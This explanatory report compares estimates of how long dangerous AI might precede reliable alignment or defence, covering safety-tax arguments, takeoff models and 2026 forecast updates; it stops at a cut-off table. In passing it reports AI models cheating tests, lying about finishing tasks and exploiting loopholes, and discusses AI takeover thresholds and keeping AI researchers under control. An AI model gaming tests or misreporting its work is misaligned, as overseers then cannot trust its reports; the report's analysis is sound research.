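# How many years separate dangerous AI from reliable alignment or defence: the published estimates compared

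## What the gap is and what the estimates measure

Artificial intelligence may become able to cause a catastrophe before anyone knows how to make it reliably safe or how to protect society from it. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies disagree about how long that dangerous period would last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called a six-week delay in training his company's next model "very substantial". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published a day later, Lifland (2026) replied on behalf of the forecasting group AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown".

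Both statements could be true. Amodei compared six weeks with the short leads that competing companies have over each other, while Lifland was talking about how long safety research needs. Published estimates often differ in what they measure, so comparing them requires some care.

### Where the gap starts

In this report, the gap is the time between when someone could first build AI capable of causing a catastrophe and when robust alignment or robust defence exists. Robust alignment means methods that give well-founded confidence that an AI of a given ability does what its developers intend, even when nobody supervises it. Robust defence means protection that keeps the harm small even if dangerous AI is widely available or misaligned. Because the gap starts when someone could build such AI, whether or not anyone does, a developer that holds back from building it reduces the world's exposure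 but doesn't shorten the gap.

Sources disagree about which AI ability to count from. Forecasters often choose AI that automates AI research. Lifland uses the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" for a system that matches the top human researchers and fully automates AI research and development. Such a system may not be able to hurt anyone itself, but it could begin a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and dangerous systems might then follow quickly. Lifland treats AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work as a separate, later milestone. The AI Futures Project modelled a rule under which companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. In its model, the rule delayed the earlier milestone by a median of about two months and the later one by three and a half to five months, so the same policy looks about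 twice as effective when measured by the later milestone.

Writers on loss of control measure the gap from the point when AI could take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a usable version of this threshold in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), which is concerned with situations where an AI that went rogue would have a genuine option of succeeding. By that standard, the start of the gap depends on the world as well as the model, since better monitoring or computer security removes some of the AI's options and makes the start later.

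A third candidate is AI that helps an amateur make a weapon. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the possibility that new technologies give small groups extreme destructive power without giving other people the means of defence. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that many AI companies' safety policies consider catastrophic cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm, and lists loss of control as a different kind of catastrophe. Helping an amateur probably requires less capable AI than taking over does, so a gap that starts here may start years earlier. It may also need a different end point, because alignment does little against a person who wants to do harm and can retrain an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

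### Where it ends

The most demanding end point is a theory of alignment good enough for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, set roughly this standard. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding or methods. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky thought human scientists could solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that the difficulty lay in solving it in time and on the first critical try. He offered the hundred years as an example of ample time, not as an estimate of the gap, and did not say how much of it the work would take.

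On this view, it would also be hard to know when the gap had closed. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares alignment with astronomy, where scholars had agreed by 500 CE that the Sun went around the Earth and kept believing it until Galileo's telescope showed otherwise. If researchers agreed on a false theory of alignment and then built superintelligence, they might not get the chance astronomers had to discover and correct their mistake.

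Others would accept methods that work well enough for models at one level of ability. Anthropic describes such a procedure on its Alignment Science blog. Developers audit a model during training with several methods at once. When they see signs of misalignment, they look quickly for an approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They stop when, as best they can tell, the model is well aligned, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way. The procedure doesn't require a general theory, so it could be ready much sooner than one, at least for models that these methods can audit effectively.

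This end point may not last. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, frames the task as having enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage is safe. Each stage then has its own gap, and closing one gives little evidence about the next. Many researchers worry about the step past human ability. According to Reed's summary of an interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

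Defences that make alignment less critical could also end the gap. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But these tools arrive together with the threat, and society still needs time to put them to use. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) reports a widespread view that AI will very soon cause problems in cybersecurity, physical security, politics and biosecurity, and that society's infrastructure will need much more time to adapt.

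Even people who agree on the kind of solution can mean different dates by "solved". *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions* distinguishes a "whiteboard solution", the first sketch of an idea that would work, from a solution that developers have put into practice, and assumes five years between them. In its example, developers who need a working solution by 2036 need the idea by 2031. This assumed five-year delay is longer than some estimates of the entire gap.

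### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Required time is how long the safety work would take. Lifland estimates "many years" and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Required time depends partly on how much of the research AI can do. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research would help a great deal because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he adds that the time available still matters when AIs do most of the work. Lifland's estimate already allows for such help, and he calls the companies' plans for it "nebulous". One of the main disagreements between the two camps is how much AI labour shortens the work.

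Lead time is how long the leading developer or country can spend on safety before a rival catches up. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sets out a fallback plan for a world with no global pause. Under this plan, the safety-minded companies stop together on the brink of superintelligence, spend their joint lead on alignment research, and release a system just before the others overtake them. Estimates of the lead vary with the choice of rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a usable lead of less than a month.

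Diffusion lag is the time between the first system gaining an ability and many other actors having access to that ability. It is longer than lead time, which ends when one serious rival has the ability. The two call for different responses, because two companies might agree to wait but several hundred users of a downloaded model will not.

The last quantity is the extra time a careful project needs compared with a careless one. It is part of the safety tax, which is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make an AI safe. The extra time counts only the delay to the finished system, whereas required time counts all of the safety work, including what researchers finish early or do alongside other work.

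An invented timeline shows how far apart these numbers can be. None of the dates is a forecast.

| Date | Invented event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Developer A starts a project to build very advanced AI | Common starting date for a careful and a careless version of the project |
| January 2029 | Researchers begin the work that robust alignment requires | Required time starts |
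| January 2030 | Developer A, cutting corners, has AI able to cause a catastrophe | The gap, the lead and the diffusion lag start |
| September 2030 | Developer B builds an equally able system | Lead time: 8 months |
| July 2032 | Ten more actors have the ability, most of them through an open-weight model | Diffusion lag: 2½ years |
| January 2034 | Researchers finish methods for robust alignment | Required time: 5 years. The gap: 4 years |
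| July 2034 | A careful version of A's project would have finished, after six months of applying the methods | Extra time: 4½ years |

Someone could correctly describe this history as a problem of eight months or of five years. Even if Developer A followed Alexander's plan, stopping in January 2030 and using its whole lead for safety, the lead would cover only 8 of the 48 months. An agreement with B, faster research or defences would have to cover the other 40.

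### Why the length matters, and how it can fall below zero

Each year the gap lasts brings another chance that a dangerous system escapes control or that somebody misuses one. Each additional developer or user brings further chances, with its own security, staff and willingness to cut corners. A useful unit is the actor-year, which is one developer or user holding dangerous AI for one year. In the invented timeline, if every actor keeps its system until January 2034, the total is about 22 actor-years. About 18 of them fall in the last year and a half, after the technology has spread to twelve actors. A delay at the end of a gap can therefore add far more risk than an equal delay at the start.

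That count wrongly treats all actors as equally dangerous. Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold them back when something seems wrong. This is a fair objection to any calculation that assumes a constant yearly risk, but the length of the gap still matters because good choices by one company do not bind the other eleven. The chances of disaster are also not fully independent across developers. If they all rely on the same flawed method, the first few systems may reveal most of the danger, and later ones may add less than a simple count implies.

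The gap can be zero or negative. Suppose the researchers in the timeline had begun their five years of work in January 2024. They would have finished in January 2029, a year before anyone could build the dangerous system, and the gap would have been minus one year. The gap would also be negative if defences were in place before the attack they guard against became possible. People who expect safety methods to keep pace with each new generation of models are in effect predicting a gap of about zero, although they seldom put it that way. A negative gap would not guarantee safety, since a careless developer could still ignore the methods if they were too burdensome to use.

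### Reading an estimate out of a source that never states one

An explicit estimate gives a length for the gap or for one of the quantities above. Lifland's is explicit, though vague. Most of the others are implicit, and the reader has to work them out. In a scenario, the reader subtracts the date when AI first crosses some dangerous threshold from the date when the characters have safety methods they can rely on. A takeoff model gives the time between two levels of ability, which limits how long safety researchers have between them but does not show how long they need. A company's plans may include a target date for automating research and perhaps another for safety. With surveys, the reader compares the answers to two questions. Often a source gives only one of the two dates needed. Irving, in Reed's summary, expects that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but gives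 no date for alignment, so the gap cannot be calculated.

Subtracting one date from the other can mislead even when a publication gives both. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The intervals in the story belong to one possible course of events, and the story has two endings. The same group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction, so the ten years are weak evidence of how long alignment takes and no evidence that such a delay will happen.

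Plans for using a lead can also be mistaken for estimates of how long alignment will take. *Contra Scott on SURA* summarises Alexander's proposal as having the companies release their system at the last possible moment before competitors catch up, so the competitors' progress determines the date. A plan that includes six months of alignment research shows that its author expects to have six months, and it would include the same six months even if the work needed ten years.

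In a survey, the gap between the median dates can differ from the median of the respondents' own gaps. If three respondents expect dangerous AI in 2029, 2032 and 2040, and robust alignment in 2030, 2041 and 2036 respectively, the median dates are 2032 and 2036, which suggests a gap of four years. The respondents' own gaps are one year, nine years and minus four years, with a median of one. Published summaries usually report the median for each question separately, so the gap a reader calculates may be one that few respondents would endorse. Some questions set no date at all. For this reason, Globaia, which converts several forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 into yearly risks, could not convert the 10% figure from a 2026 survey of 1,580 AI researchers.

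## Engineering arguments about how much longer safe AI takes to build

Engineers usually need longer to build something that must not fail than something that may fail. Several writers have used this observation to estimate how much extra time a careful AI project needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most precise version in 2017, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the website Arbital. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work.) He wrote for readers who accepted that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal but doubted that making one safe would take much longer.

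### Yudkowsky's proposition

Yudkowsky compares two projects that have the same discoveries about AI capabilities and similar computing resources. The careful project hurries where it can, but keeps a more than 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI. The careless project takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He proposes that, in the ordinary case, the careful project needs at least 50% more serial time than the careless one, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time that adding workers can't shorten.

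| Careless project takes | 50% of that | Minimum extra time | Careful project takes at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 1½ years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years |

The two-year limit applies to any project longer than four years. The limit makes the claim easier to defend, but doesn't mean that Yudkowsky expects the delay to stop at two years. Even the minimum delay is long compared with the few months that, according to Amodei, usually separate American companies. A three-month lead would cover the delay only if a careless team could finish the project in six months or less.

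The 25% standard is low, since a project that barely meets it will fail about three times in four. Robust alignment requires well-founded confidence, which would presumably take longer to reach, but the proposition includes no estimate of how much longer.

Yudkowsky also doesn't specify where a project begins, and companies now build a series of models, each drawing on the last. Ten years of this work could count as one project, with a minimum delay of two years, or as ten one-year projects, each needing at least six more months, for a minimum total of five years. Two people could therefore accept his proposition and still disagree by years about the delay it implies.

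### The evidence from other fields

Yudkowsky argues mainly from a list of demands, any one of which, in his experience, normally adds at least 50% to development time. They include safety of any kind, working the first time in conditions that nobody can test beforehand, avoiding even one catastrophic failure, and meeting a user's complicated wishes. He thinks a project that faced two or more of these would be extraordinarily lucky to avoid such a delay, and an aligned superintelligence would face all of them.

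He gives four examples. Engineers check a space probe's design far more thoroughly before launch because they can't repair it afterwards. The developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, wrote less code than larger Linux projects, and he guesses that they spent well over 50% more time on each function. For hospital equipment, he tries to exclude mere bureaucracy and still puts the cost of real safety testing at probably more than 50%. NASA produced almost error-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line.

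The NASA figure is the only specific number among these comparisons, and it measures money. An organisation could spend 100 times as much on each line of code and still finish on schedule if it hired enough reviewers. The other comparisons rest on Yudkowsky's impressions. A proper test would compare the calendar times of similar projects with and without strict safety demands. He doesn't offer one, so his examples make a delay likely but don't show that 50% is the right minimum.

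He also lists work that only the careful project would do. Its staff would build a second AI to inspect the first. They would keep their code off rented cloud servers and have people approve every major step the system took, which would limit it to human speed. Before letting the system act, they would question it at length about what it expected to happen. When something surprised them, they would stop and investigate, whereas a careless team would try patches until the system ran again. They would also have to strengthen every part, because nobody knows in advance which one will nearly fail.

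This list is better evidence of a delay than the comparisons are. For the delay to be zero, every item would have to be done alongside the main work without slowing it. A separate team could build the inspecting AI that way, but people can't question a finished system until it exists. Yudkowsky doesn't say how long each item would take, though, so nobody can add up the times to check the 50%.

Finally, he argues that people underestimate how long projects take. He recalls an experiment in which students gave nearly the same completion times for the best case and the average case, then usually finished slightly later than their own worst-case estimate. Early AI researchers made a similar mistake when they assigned computer vision to two undergraduates for a summer. Someone who thinks alignment will add only 10% to development time may be picturing a project in which nothing goes wrong.

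That is a good reason to distrust a low estimate, but careless projects overrun too. If both projects take twice as long as planned, the careful one still takes longer by the same percentage. Optimism increases that percentage only if safety work runs into more unexpected problems than capability work. It may well, since fewer people have tried it, but the students' estimates are not evidence of that.

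### Whether the comparisons apply to neural networks

Most of Yudkowsky's examples are things that engineers design part by part. An OpenBSD developer can read a line of code, find the fault and correct it. Modern AI developers mostly can't work this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated training process sets the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine an AI's behaviour, and that nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the AI a particular goal.

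Some of the listed precautions make little sense for such a system. Yudkowsky expected careful programmers to keep enormous neural networks out of the parts of an AI that people had to trust. Today's leading systems are almost entirely enormous neural networks, so following that rule would mean abandoning the design, which would add far more than 50% to development time. Other safety work has become easier, because developers can change many behaviours at once by training a model on new examples. Monitoring, human approval and testing carry over fairly well, since they don't depend on how developers built the system.

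Developers also have to rely more on testing when nobody can read the reasons for a system's behaviour, but passing a thousand tests doesn't show how an AI will act in a situation unlike any of them. Scher and colleagues point out that in 2025 leading models still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as ability gradually rises, so that no system has to leap drastically from low to high intelligence. If he is right, AI developers have an advantage over the builders of a space probe, because they can correct many mistakes along the way. The switch to neural networks could therefore make the delay either shorter or much longer than Yudkowsky's examples suggest.

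### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that hiring more people would not help a company with the safety work that matters most. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

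The whole programme takes 25 years whether 184 or 10,000 researchers work on it. If AGI is 26 years away in this example, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, because AGI then arrives a year before the programme can finish. This holds even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares uses the example to criticise people who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that their work advances alignment more.

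Soares's numbers are illustrative, and he says his real picture is more complicated. He expects long serial pieces of work because of the history of mathematics and physics. Researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts, and sometimes only a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to question it, finds better ones. He thinks many people can study the behaviour of existing models in parallel, but developing a theory of how minds work takes long stretches of connected thought.

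One reader of the post objected that Soares's examples were nearly all theoretical, and that engineering gets much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that an enormous number of engineers could help once somebody works out how to do it in principle. This answer seems right if alignment needs a new theory. If developers can get by with practical methods that they improve through experiment, much less of the work is serial. Soares doesn't estimate how much of the work is serial.

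### MIRI's proposal for a halt

MIRI's governance researchers want the world to stop developing more capable AI for long enough to do this work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), they wrote that the necessary progress "may take decades of dedicated effort", but that nobody knows exactly how hard the problem is. They describe a short pause of months to years to allow time to arrange a moratorium lasting years or longer. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

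They argue that the field is young, that neural networks are opaque and that experts disagree widely about how difficult alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Even if alignment were quick, governments would also want at least several years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. The conditions they suggest for lifting the halt include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. That condition alone would keep the halt in place for some time after a breakthrough.

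These figures are closer to a safety margin than a forecast. In its announcement of the agreement, MIRI proposes a halt designed to last for decades "should we need that much time". Scher and colleagues note that leaders could later shorten it. Someone who thought five years would probably be enough, but saw a one-in-five chance of needing 25, might reasonably want the same design.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research, so humans would do most of the alignment work, with limited help from AI. Their estimate of decades is therefore hard to compare with those of people who expect AI to do most of the work. The same problem could take 30 years under a halt and three years with very capable AI assistants, if those assistants were trustworthy.

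### The case for a small delay

Writers on alignment usually call the safety tax the "alignment tax". LessWrong's entry *Alignment tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so developers have no reason to release the unaligned version. At the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless. Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes: persuading developers to accept it, and reducing it through research that makes AI easier to align.

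The alignment tax could even be negative. Customers prefer a model that follows instructions and tells the truth, so companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment work. Gleave (2025) urged safety researchers in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* to develop techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages, because the world is only as safe as its least safe model. But even *The case for a negative alignment tax* concedes that robust techniques of this kind do not exist in practice.

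Commercial pressure is most effective at getting companies to fix failures that customers notice. It gives them less reason to fix an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power, and Christiano himself expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. A technique with a negative tax on performance, meaning one that improves the product, can also still delay its release.

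AI labour could shorten the delay much more. Christiano expects AI systems to propose ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they will also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. He believes that research in virtually every field is much easier to check than to produce. He doesn't treat MIRI's lack of success as strong evidence that alignment is hard, because society has put very little total effort into it, and he concludes that "we mostly don't know" how hard it is.

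Faster or better researchers can shorten one of Soares's 25-year pieces of serial work, even though adding more researchers can't. An AI that did the same chain of reasoning ten times as fast would finish one in two and a half years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that automating research in general could give each researcher more intelligence and better judgement about what to try, as well as multiplying the number of researchers. New AI models also replace old ones within months, so a field whose researchers are AIs might abandon bad concepts sooner than a human field does, unless the models learn those concepts from human work.

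Another reader of Soares's post called the hopeful version of this "alignment escape velocity". Researchers would use AI aligned by today's rough methods to develop methods for aligning the next, more capable AI, and developers would wait for those methods before building it.

### What AI labour speeds up

AI labour speeds up capability research as well as safety research, as Christiano accepts. For example, a careless project might take four years and a careful one six, a delay of two years. If AI makes all the work four times as fast, the delay falls to six months. If it instead makes capability work eight times as fast but the extra safety work only twice as fast, the careless project takes six months and the delay falls to one year. The delay is then twice as long as the careless project, rather than half as long, and rivals with the same AI labour will also catch up sooner.

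*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives reasons to expect automation to speed up capability research more than alignment research. Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the opportunity to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results mean for the powerful one. People often make systematic mistakes in such judgements. If developers train AIs to do alignment research by rewarding them for human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

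Combining the results is difficult too. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous hidden goal. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they share one flaw, it could be as high as 30%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced research to share more flaws than human research does, because copies of one model have the same training. They also report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily, so the warning is mainly about harder work.

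Christiano's confidence in checking and this warning may apply to different kinds of research, which Carlsmith separates in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Much alignment research is experimental and looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can do little except think about it. The early successes fit this division. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI agents to reduce known problems such as deception and sycophancy, chosen partly because many of them already had public benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, but these were tasks where a score showed whether the agents had succeeded.

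If AI speeds up only the work that people can check, the rest soon takes up most of the time. For example, if AI does 20 years of a 25-year serial research programme ten times as fast and leaves the other five years unchanged, the total is seven years. Doing the faster part 100 times as fast reduces the total only to 5.2 years. Carlsmith hopes to avoid this limit by using automated experimental research to help automate conceptual research. But AI that was good at conceptual research might also be close to superintelligence. In Reed's interview, Irving names the difference between easily checked tasks and tasks that need judgement as the largest uncertainty about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

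Scher and colleagues describe a similar dilemma. Early AGI may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and a more capable system would be more dangerous to build and use. Developers would also need to align the AIs doing this research, or get useful work out of them while keeping them under control. Scher and colleagues allow that using AI to solve alignment might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today.

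These arguments give good reason to expect some delay, because a careful project has to do work that a careless one skips, and at least part of that work, such as investigating a surprising result before continuing, delays everything else. They do not establish how long the delay would be. Yudkowsky's 50% is a judgement about other fields, Soares made up his 25 years to illustrate a point, and Christiano's reply contains no figure. Calculating the delay would require estimates of how much of the remaining research is serial and how much AI can speed up that part.

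## Takeoff models and the time they leave for safety work

How much AI labour can help with alignment depends on how long researchers can use it before far more capable systems arrive. Forecasters estimate this period with takeoff models, which simulate AI speeding up AI research. For example, they may estimate the time between AI that does all of a company's programming and superintelligence.

### How a takeoff model works

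The AI Futures Project published one of the most detailed takeoff models, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It tracks AI ability through "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Most of the model is about how fast researchers find better algorithms and training methods, which make the software more efficient.

That depends on how many useful experiments a company can run, which takes programmers and computing power, and on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model assumes that a human researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median one. As AI improves, it takes over more of the programming, then starts to choose experiments better than the company's weaker researchers, and eventually better than all of them.

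Several effects limit the speed of takeoff. Improvements get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, extra labour helps less and less when computing power is short, and programmers get in each other's way. In the model's default settings, quadrupling the number of programmers helps only as much as doubling the original team's working speed.

The central equation is short:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

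Here S is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort, and β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The feedback arises because better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does better research, so R depends on S. If R is proportional to S^m, where m measures how much each software improvement helps the research, then the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if m is larger than β, and more time if m is smaller.

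For example, let β be 0.5, so that every doubling of efficiency makes further progress 1.41 times as hard, and let the first doubling take six months. If m is 1, research effort doubles with each doubling of efficiency, which more than makes up for the harder problems. The next doublings take 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 and 1.5 months, and software becomes 32 times as efficient in about 17 months. If m is 0.25, research effort rises by 19% with each doubling of efficiency. The next doublings take 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 and 12 months, and the same improvement takes about 44 months.

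Even the feedback loop that fades speeds up progress a lot, since the same five doublings would take about 67 months without feedback. In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, which is impossible, so modellers cap software efficiency. A company will usually be buying more chips as well, which can keep progress going after the feedback has faded.

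*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, expresses the same condition with one number, r, which is m divided by β in the notation above. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. The value of r is lower when good ideas run out quickly or when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the rate at which AI software has improved with the growth in the number of people working on it. It finds that the software has probably improved faster, which suggests that r is above 1 and the loop would accelerate. But companies also gave researchers far more computing power in those years, so some of the progress attributed to additional researchers may have come from larger experiments. If so, the true r is lower, and copying AI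 researchers would achieve less than the historical figures suggest.

### How long takeoff lasts in each model

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) estimates the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson guessed that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and his median estimate was three years. With his settings, the model also put AGI around 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updated versions give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. AI that can do only 20% of cognitive tasks may not be able to cause a catastrophe, so some of the three years could pass before AI becomes dangerous.

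The takeoff forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 starts later, with a superhuman coder, an AI that programs as well as a company's best engineers but much faster. The forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach each further milestone without AI help, then how much AI would speed up the work. If people alone would need five years and AI made the research ten times as fast, the step would take six months. Their median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about one year. In their model, each doubling of research speed took roughly 70% as long as the one before.

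Davidson's later work with Forethought estimates how much AI progress would follow from better software alone once AI has fully automated AI research. Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would. AI could become that much more capable in the time a government might need to pass a law, though these estimates do not give a date for superintelligence.

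The AI Futures Model predicted slower progress than *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by the same group. Its main milestones are, in order, the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence. The Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its whole human programming staff. With the settings Eli Lifland considered most likely, research taste alone did not produce an accelerating loop, and each doubling of research speed took about 20% longer than the last, though doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. In the median simulation, superintelligence came five years after the Automated Coder.

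Lifland's own median was two years, and *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of a year and a half. Both thought the model left out factors that would speed up takeoff. For example, AI might automate the design and manufacture of chips, or companies with vast amounts of AI labour might switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These are reasonable guesses, but they cut the interval by more than half, from the five years in Lifland's model to the two years in his own judgement.

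### The November 2026 update

The dates in these forecasts have changed considerably. The models behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the median three to five years later, mostly because the group had corrected its modelling and much less because of new evidence. About three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

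The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than any of his co-authors did, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

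Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, gives the yearly rise as about 29 points, up from about 15. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two of programming to test, and that with AI he tries more of them.

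METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues therefore concluded that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 above that rate is about 0.7. When they reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in their model, AI reached that figure only in about April 2027, five months later than it apparently has in reality. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

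For AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, it has to boost researchers' labour by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the case where AI doubles the overall pace. Part of all progress comes from larger training runs, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Better software also depends on both researchers' labour and experimental computing power. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to software, or about four to nine times. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the boost to labour has to be roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because METR found in an earlier experiment that people overestimate how much AI speeds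 them up.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date. In one, they kept only those of their existing simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of these reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. The dates moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, since that implies slower growth. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027. Staff reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028. A simple model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if software progress can accelerate without more chips.

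The February date deserves the least weight. Fewer than 4% of the simulations contained such a speed-up, so the calculation relies on rare runs with extreme settings. The group concluded that the model was wrong somewhere but could not find the error. The other dates avoid this problem, but most of them extrapolate from about a year of trends at a single company.

The measurement is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If 1.4 is right and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.3. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the figure may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence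 could help other developers. Outsiders can check the rise in test scores against a published graph, but they largely have to trust METR's judgement on the 80%.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2022 expected AI to greatly accelerate alignment research, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. These forecasters now disagree mostly about whether the first milestone is one year away or a few.

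| Forecast | Start | End | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% | 3 years | – |
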